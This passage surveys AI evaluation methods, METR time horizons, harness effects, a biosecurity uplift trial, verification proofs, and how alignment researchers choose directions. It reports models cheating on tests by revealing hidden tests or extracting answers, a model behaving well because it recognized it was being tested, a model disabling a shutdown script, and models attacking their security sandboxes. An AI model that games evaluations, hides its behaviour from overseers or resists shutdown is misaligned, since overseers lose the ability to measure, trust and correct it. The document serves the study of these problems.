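Even a rate that low can matter to someone who tries often. At a success rate of 1%, 300 more attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Testers would need about 28,000 attempts without a success to show that a person who makes 1,000 attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding even once.

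Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't help as much as it seems to. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model fails ten times on each of 30 tasks, the 300 failures are evidence about only 30 tasks. They show that the model can reliably do at most about 10% of similar tasks. Failing 300 different tasks would lower that limit to about 1%.

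The bound also holds only for the prompt, harness, and time and token budget that the testers used. If they switch to a different harness, they can't count the earlier failures toward the new bound.

### Two harnesses for the same games

Elicitation means getting a model to perform its best, through prompts, tools, extra training or more computation. Before measuring a model, METR tries it on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the real test on separate tasks. A better combination of prompt and harness may still exist, so a score is usually only a lower bound on the model's ability.

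ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games, shows how large the effect can be. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a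 sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but the benchmark's organizers found a similar effect in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for OpenAI's next model on two harnesses. The Standard harness lets any model carry forward notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction.

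| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort, and it cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. On the Standard harness, low effort gave a worse score than none, so testers can't assume that more reasoning always helps.

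On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Someone who saw only the 62.7% might have concluded that it learns such games less efficiently than people do.

The Standard harness is still the fairer choice for comparing models, because every model gets the same interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The 99.9% score also does not show Astra's upper limit, because the benchmark has no harder games left. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

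### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates this horizon in four steps.

1. Contractors with about five years of experience on average attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
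2. The model attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and change their scores.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If t is the length of a task and h is the time horizon, it has the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

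where β determines how steeply success falls. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, for example, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do any two hours of a professional's job, because the tasks are self-contained and the contractors start without an employee's background knowledge. METR expects horizons in different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

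Making a task ten times as long for people does not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily across shorter and longer ones. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

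The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changes the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. These results therefore establish the trend across models better than the limit of any one model.

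### The 11, 71 or 270 hours of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR says time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with the tasks it used until November 2026. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, its few failures give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and how a few runs are scored can change the estimate a lot.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

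- If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is about 11 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the cheating runs, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours.

METR considers none of these figures robust. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show that it couldn't have solved the task honestly, so the 11-hour figure may understate the model's ability. The highest figure includes credit for work the model didn't do.

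*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer measurements in November. These include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Such tasks are closer to research, but their scores depend on human judgement.

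In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the blogger Ramez Naam argues that the standard horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest. His objection is compatible with treating scores as lower bounds, because a score on well-defined software tasks is a lower bound only for tasks of that kind.

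### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

What a model can help a person do also depends on the person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

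Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with access to models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time.

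Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

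Poor elicitation may explain part of the small effect. Of the people with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have increased the effect.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models keep improving and so does people's skill in using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the trial with a 2026 study of biology tasks done on a computer, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The difference suggests that handling cells and equipment is an obstacle in itself, although the two studies also differ in their tasks and measures.

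### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Developers often need to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone has tried to misuse it. They usually define a dangerous ability, choose tests that any model with this ability should pass, and elicit the model's best performance. If the model still fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability.

The argument requires the tests to be easier than the dangerous task, but people can misjudge what is easy for a model. Nguyen notes that models able to solve research-level mathematics problems have also claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The argument also assumes that a model performs as well as it can, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back in evaluations.

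In 2025, METR argued in this way about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the horizon was too uncertain for this argument. METR instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research, so this conclusion rests partly on a forecast.

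Outsiders may also be unable to check the evidence. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is reached when its models speed up the work enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had not reached this threshold, and gave METR 11 weeks to examine the claim. METR estimated that the pace of research had doubled. If AI caused 80% of that doubling, AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast, which is just below the threshold, but METR's margin of uncertainty extends well past it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

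### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer claim from its tests that all its models were below the Critical level in its safety rules. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

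Without waiting for proof that Astra had this ability, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model if that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also broke into a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

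OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, and its case for safety now depended on safeguards rather than on the model being unable to do harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions. In tests with prompts meant to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring were supposed to catch the forbidden requests that Astra didn't refuse.

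OpenAI also gave models very hard tasks in which they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The rule of 3/n applies here too. If there had been 100 such tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%, and that limit would apply only to situations like those tested.

### Proofs about trained networks

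A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody has tried. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 why such proofs are hard to find even for simple networks. They studied networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and asked whether any input in a given range makes the network's output break a given rule. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in NP.

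The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "x or y or not z" then becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − (1 − z))

which is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The network adds up one such term for each condition in the formula, and a few more units exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The total can equal the number of conditions only if the formula has a solution. A program that quickly verified every network of this kind would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

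This is a worst-case result, and some useful networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. Once the active units are known, such a network is linear and easy to check. But 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible activity patterns, so the method must rule out most of them without checking each one. Newer programs can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether any tiny change to one picture would change its label.

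Knowing how a network works can shorten a proof of how well it performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained transformers with one layer and one attention head to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A computer can prove how well a model performs by trying them all, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the list.

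The trained head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues used this mechanism to prove a bound on how much the other numbers can affect the answer, without checking every combination. They compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, because they replaced details of the weights with worst-case assumptions. The main obstacle was small, patternless variation in the weights, because its worst-case effects add up.

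Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer, which they had trained to combine two permutations of five objects. There are only 14,400 pairs of permutations. Their proof method ran three times as fast as checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

By comparison, a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹¹ different prompts of 100 tokens. A proof about a language model would also need an exact statement of what the model must or must not do. "Outputs the largest number" is exact, but nobody has a mathematical definition of helping someone break into a computer, and the same code can be used to test a system's defences or to attack it.

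## How researchers choose directions without a predictive theory

Researchers can test a model only once it is finished, but they must choose what to build or study years earlier. They have no theory that predicts which methods will work, so they rely on small results, trends and arguments whose weight is hard to judge. Some bet that neural networks would keep improving as they grew. Others must choose methods for making AI systems safe when those systems may not exist yet.

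### The evidence for larger networks

In the 1990s and 2000s, most machine-learning researchers preferred methods with mathematical guarantees. The leading one was the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Training one always finds the best solution, while gradient descent on a network with hidden layers may get stuck at a worse one. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on neural networks anyway.

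Researchers who favoured neural networks had some evidence for their choice. According to LeCun, networks from his group at AT&T were reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States by the late 1990s. But neural networks and support vector machines both had error rates of about 1% on the standard set of handwritten digits, so that test gave no reason to expect networks to do better on other tasks.

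In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million parameters in ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The three researchers reported that their results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer. They expected further gains from faster processors and bigger datasets alone.

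OpenAI had similar evidence when it moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It trained GPT-2 in four sizes in 2019, and scores on many tasks rose steadily with size, though some were still very poor. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, and the smallest answered no more than 1%. These results could support either scepticism or optimism about larger models.

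GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. Kaplan's scaling law implied that this increase would cut the loss by about 30% if data were plentiful, but the law came from models no larger than GPT-2 and did not predict scores on particular tasks. GPT-3's loss stayed close to the trend, and the model correctly answered 29.9% of the factual questions when its prompt included examples.

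OpenAI could also afford the loss if GPT-3 failed. Outside estimates put the cost of GPT-3's computation at several million dollars, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019. A bet like this can be sensible even if it will probably fail, so its success doesn't show that OpenAI had good reason to be confident.

### *The Bitter Lesson*

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, turned the case for scale into a general rule. He argues that researchers usually plan as if available computation were fixed, which would make building human knowledge into a program one of the few ways to improve it. But computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys about six times as much after five years and a thousand times as much after 20.

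Search and learning can make use of extra computation. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first, but that progress then levels off and the knowledge can even get in the way. His examples are chess, where Deep Blue won through massive search; Go, where the same thing happened 20 years later; speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract; and computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

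The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people still supply much of what makes these systems work. For instance, convolution applies the same small pattern detector across a whole image, which builds in the knowledge that a cat looks the same wherever it appears. Sutton himself lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision networks still use.

Later experiments support both of them. In 2020, Google researchers compared convolutional networks with transformers that have almost no built-in knowledge of images. The transformers did worse than the convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. This supports Sutton's view of the long run, though convolution was still the right choice for anyone with only 1.3 million images.

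Sutton's rule does not predict when the general method will overtake the specialized one. A chess researcher who switched to pure search in 1977 would have waited 20 years to beat the world champion. The rule also does not determine which general method to use. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models were the right path, because they learn from human text instead of their own experience.

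### Alchemy and the hardware lottery

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper from ten years earlier. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made advances in metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but their theories were wrong. He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing systems but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

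One of his examples was an engineer's report that a change in how some software rounded numbers had raised a network's error rate from under 25% to almost 100%. Another was batch normalization, a popular technique that rescales the signals between layers. Its inventors said it worked by reducing the drift in each layer's inputs during training, but nobody had shown this. A year later, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added drift to networks that used the technique, and the networks still trained about as well, so the standard explanation was probably wrong.

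LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He pointed out that inventions have often come before the theories that explain them. Simon and colleagues later gave the examples of steam engines, which helped motivate thermodynamics, and aeroplanes, which helped motivate aerodynamic theory. LeCun also warned that the same demand for guarantees had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results.

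The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Rahimi and Recht wanted simple theorems and simple experiments that explain why a method works, but they did not ask anyone to stop using methods that lacked a proof. LeCun agreed that understanding is valuable. His historical argument is a strong case for keeping a method that works. It is a weaker case for accepting unexplained fragility, because engineers who don't know why a change in rounding ruined one network can't tell which others are at risk.

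In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but these methods became practical on a large scale only when researchers adapted graphics processors made for video games. These processors do many identical calculations at once, and most of a neural network's computation is of this kind.

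A method that needs other operations will run slowly on such chips. Hooker's examples include capsule networks, an alternative to ordinary convolutional networks. Comparing two methods at equal running time therefore measures both how good each one is and how well it suits the chip. The advantage of methods already in use can grow, because manufacturers design new chips for them. But companies also build new hardware for a method once it shows promise, as Google did for neural networks.

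### Allowing for survivorship

Stories about persistence leave out most of the people who persisted. Suppose 40 groups each stick with an unfashionable idea that has a 5% chance of success. On average, two will succeed, and both can describe how they ignored their critics. Their stories would give the next group no reason to put its chances above 5%.

Two large projects begun in the 1980s failed to produce general AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent ten years developing parallel computers for logic programming, and Douglas Lenat's Cyc project spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand. Cyc fits Sutton's pattern, but the Japanese project fits it less well because it counted on much more computation, as Sutton recommends.

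The better argument for scale is that results had improved with model size in several trials before anyone paid for the largest models. Few of the failed projects had such a trend. This evidence is still weaker than it now seems, because researchers are also more likely to remember trends that continued than trends that stopped.

### Theory first, or methods for the worst case

Researchers who bet on scale could test that bet by building a larger network. Alignment researchers often cannot test their methods this way, because a method that works on current models may fail on more capable ones, and the failure could be dangerous.

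The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began with theory because its researchers thought that people might get only one chance with a powerful system, so trial and error would not be enough. They compared the situation with chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a machine with unlimited computation could play perfectly, which gave later programmers something to approximate. MIRI thought that nobody could yet describe a safe AI system, even assuming unlimited computation. One result of its work was logical induction (2016), a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, though it is far too slow to use.

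The main objection is that MIRI's idealized agents have little in common with networks trained by gradient descent. MIRI's researchers replied that people who are confused about a simple, idealized agent will not understand a messier one any better. The reply is reasonable, but it does not show that solving the ideal case would help with trained networks.

MIRI has since turned to advocating a pause in AI development, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without one. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, had concluded that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. That push was separate from the work on idealized agents, but in June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it was also parting ways with the researchers who did that work. One reader objected that a pause is useful only if somebody does research during it.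 In 2026, MIRI was publishing policy memos and had started a news channel about AI.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, also works mainly with theory but tests it differently. ARC expects that today's methods would lead to severe misalignment if developers scaled them up far enough. Christiano proposes a training method and then looks for one plausible story in which it produces a dangerous system. If he finds one, he rejects or repairs the method. He does this on paper, so he doesn't need to wait for the dangerous system to exist.

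In ARC's best-known problem, an AI guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. Its developers train it to answer whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which people know the answer. A system that answers from the AI's own information about the diamond would do as well in training as one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the video is misleading, and people cannot label those cases correctly.

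This standard may reject methods that would work well in practice, just as worst-case complexity can make an easy task look hopeless. But the worst case matters more in alignment than in most tasks, because a system that works against its overseers may look for the situations where their method fails.

ARC now wants to explain how a network produces its behaviour, in a form that a program can use even if no person could read it. The aim is to estimate the risk of very rare failures without having to observe one. Suppose a network fails only if 30 conditions hold at once, and each holds half the time. If the conditions are independent, the chance of failure is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. To support that figure as an upper limit, random testing would need about three billion trials without a failure. The calculation needs no trials, but it can be badly wrong if the conditions are connected,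 so the explanation has to account for the connections.

According to *Competing with sampling*, the central conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is that there is always a method that, given enough advice about a network's structure, estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights, which are much simpler than trained language models.

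One objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that there seems to be no way for an explanation of limited size to cover any scheming while leaving out everything else that doesn't affect the model's performance. Scheming means that the model hides its real aims, and the explanation must cover it even if it contributes nothing to performance. In 2026 an ARC researcher replied that the group had much clearer and bolder answers than a year earlier, but that these might not reassure the critic. *Returning to ARC* reports that its writer has come back as executive director and will spend six months mainly on this agenda, which the post calls an ambitious bet.

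### A portfolio, or problems with feedback

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) treats the difficulty of alignment as uncertain and considers three scenarios. In the easy scenario, existing training methods are nearly sufficient. In the intermediate one, making AI safe takes a lot of scientific work but is possible. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very powerful systems safe, and researchers can help most by proving this and warning others. Anthropic therefore researches both how to make models safe and how to find out how safe they are.

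A project's value depends on what it would change in each scenario. Better training methods matter most in the intermediate scenario, because they add little in the easy one and cannot solve the problem in the pessimistic one. Tests for dangerous behaviour are useful in all three because they help researchers tell which scenario is real.

A serious objection is that Anthropic sells advanced models, which speeds up the race and gives the company a reason to decide that the problem is easy. Anthropic replied that much safety research needs the most capable models, because some dangers may not appear in smaller ones. That justifies having such models more than selling them, although sales pay for the research. Researchers also need time to learn from a portfolio's results. METR's estimate in 2026 that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled suggests there may be less time than the plan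 assumed.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studies how a network's internal calculations produce its output. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems where it can test on current models whether a method works.

The change followed a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features that researchers hope people can understand. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the team kept reducing the error of these reconstructions but did not know how low it had to be for the method to be useful. The team learned more by trying the method on practical tasks. Contrary to the team's expectations, the features mostly don't seem to have helped detectors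 work on unfamiliar inputs. The method did help researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's internal calculations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better. It is difficult to make sure that subtracting the vector removes only the recognition and does not itself cause bad behaviour.

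In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that the most important discoveries rarely start with a plan for how they will be useful. The critic's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. Another commenter replied that most progress comes in small steps.

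*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different criticism, that improving a chosen measure is a poor test of whether anyone understands the network. Google DeepMind acknowledges the danger. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss real deception. The team responds by looking for such gaps and choosing tasks that require understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

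The team's approach depends on the first dangerous systems resembling current language models. If they don't, much of its work may not apply to them, although the same is true of most experimental safety research. MIRI's theory does not depend on that resemblance, but experiments do almost nothing to correct it. Since nobody knows which risk is greater, there is a good case for different groups taking different approaches.

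### Which step to try first

After choosing a direction, researchers must still decide what order to do the work in. Many start with the easy parts, which wastes effort if a later part turns out to be impossible. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

Take a project with two tasks that must both succeed. The easy one takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time. The hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a task, the expected times are:

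- Easy task first: 30 + 0.9 × 240 = 246 minutes
- Hard task first: 240 + 0.4 × 30 = 252 minutes

The easy task should therefore come first, even though the hard one is much more likely to fail. In general, let task 1 take time t₁ and fail with probability q₁, and similarly for task 2. Task 1 should come first if

t₁ + (1 − q₁)t₂ < t₂ + (1 − q₂)t₁

which simplifies to t₁/q₁ < t₂/q₂. Here the ratios are 30/0.1 = 300 and 240/0.6 = 400.

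Sorting the tasks by the ratio is enough to minimise the expected time. If two neighbouring tasks are in the wrong order, swapping them shortens the expected time without affecting the others. Sorting also avoids comparing every possible order, which Steinhardt writes soon becomes impractical with more tasks because the number of orders grows so fast. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits the sorting result to three independent discoveries between 1960 and 1969. The result holds only if the tasks can be done in any order and their chances of success are independent.

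Steinhardt's alternative assumes that a failure can appear at any moment during a task. Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* writes out the resulting failure rate for a task that takes time T and succeeds with probability p:

λ = ln(1/p)/T

Tasks with the highest rate come first. The rates are 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the order is reversed and the hard task goes first. The expected total is then about 169 minutes, compared with 170 if the easy task goes first. The order hardly matters in this example, but noticing failures early saves more than an hour.

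Order matters more when the tasks differ more. Suppose a project needs two tasks to succeed and stops if the first one fails. One task takes 12 hours and succeeds 90% of the time, and the other takes two hours and succeeds 65% of the time. Starting with the shorter task reduces the expected time from 13.8 hours to 9.8.

The rule changes when only one of several approaches has to succeed. According to *Sequential testing problem* (2025), researchers should then start with the approach that has the lowest ratio of time to probability of *success*. An approach that takes two weeks and has a 20% chance of working should come before one that takes six weeks and has a 50% chance, since the ratios are 10 and 12.

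All these probabilities are guesses. A simpler rule, which Miranda (2026) teaches from a Stanford course, is to find the biggest uncertainty in a project and reduce it first. Matuschak, in *Michael Bernstein*, doubts that researchers can usually identify the biggest uncertainty in advance. Steinhardt reports that his output rose from very little in a year to a project every four months. But he had made other changes too, and one person's experience is weak evidence.

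### Small tests, ablations and stopping rules

Researchers can often test a step without completing it. Before preparing a huge dataset, they can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Steinhardt also recommends replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats, for instance by looking up the right answers. If the whole system still does badly, improving that component alone will not fix it. Researchers can also test a simple existing method first, because a complicated method that does no better is not worth the effort.

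Small experiments can mislead researchers when the ranking of methods changes with scale, as it did for transformers and convolutional networks. Testing the methods at several sizes shows whether the gap between them is closing. Engineers can also use results on learning rates to carry some training settings from small models to large ones.

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any middle layer of their ImageNet network lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, which showed that the network's depth mattered. Removing parts one at a time can miss a part's importance when another part can do the same job. Suppose a system scores 80% with two components, 80% with either one alone and 60% with neither. Removing just one doesn't change the score, so each looks useless, even though the system needs one of them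 to reach 80%.

Comparisons also depend on how carefully researchers adjust each method's settings. Nguyen notes that the settings, details of the code and choice of benchmarks can each change how methods rank. He distinguishes exploratory research, which looks for something that works, from confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made in advance. Most AI research is exploratory, so it is especially useful when other researchers state a prediction and then repeat the experiment.

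A simple method may also answer the question before researchers need an elaborate one. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read its chain of thought and traced the behavior to conflicting instructions to finish some mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

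For open-ended work, the team tries to get a clear sign within two weeks of whether a direction is working. Researchers can extend the period once, and ideally discuss the decision with someone outside the project. The limit applies to an approach, and researchers can keep the problem and try something else, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the decades that Hinton and LeCun spent on neural networks. The team allows more time for work such as designing new architectures, where results take longer.

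The acceptable chance of failure depends on the project's purpose. *A tentative model of ambitious research projects* suggests treating this chance as a budget, perhaps 10% for a modest improvement and 90% for a very ambitious goal. Small risks use up the budget quickly. Five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, have only a 59% chance of all succeeding.

When a project fails, researchers should be careful about abandoning the whole idea. Steinhardt points out that one failed experiment may cover only a tiny share of the ways to carry out an idea. Finding out why the experiment failed is more useful than knowing only that it failed, because the reason may rule out many versions at once.

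### When a proof should redirect effort

A proof of a limit can save more time than an experiment, because it rules out every version of an approach that meets the proof's assumptions. Researchers should change direction if the proof covers the task people need, at the sizes they need, for every system they could build. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Researchers who want such a program should instead aim for one that handles common cases and otherwise answers "unknown".

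Researchers can get around most of the limits proved for neural networks by changing the method. For example, a network can compute parity if it has a hidden layer, and a model can follow a long series of rearrangements if it writes down each step. But no known method is fast enough to learn a secure cipher with a secret key from examples, so it would make sense to stop trying to do that.

The new method may not be available yet. In 1969 nobody had a good way to train hidden layers, so a laboratory that needed results within a year had reason to avoid neural networks. But the perceptron theorems did not justify the whole field's giving up the search for a training method.

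The diamond problem requires a similar change. If two systems give the same answers in every case that people can check, testing more such cases will never distinguish them. Alignment researchers therefore need other evidence, such as the network's internal calculations, or a reason to think that training favours the honest system.
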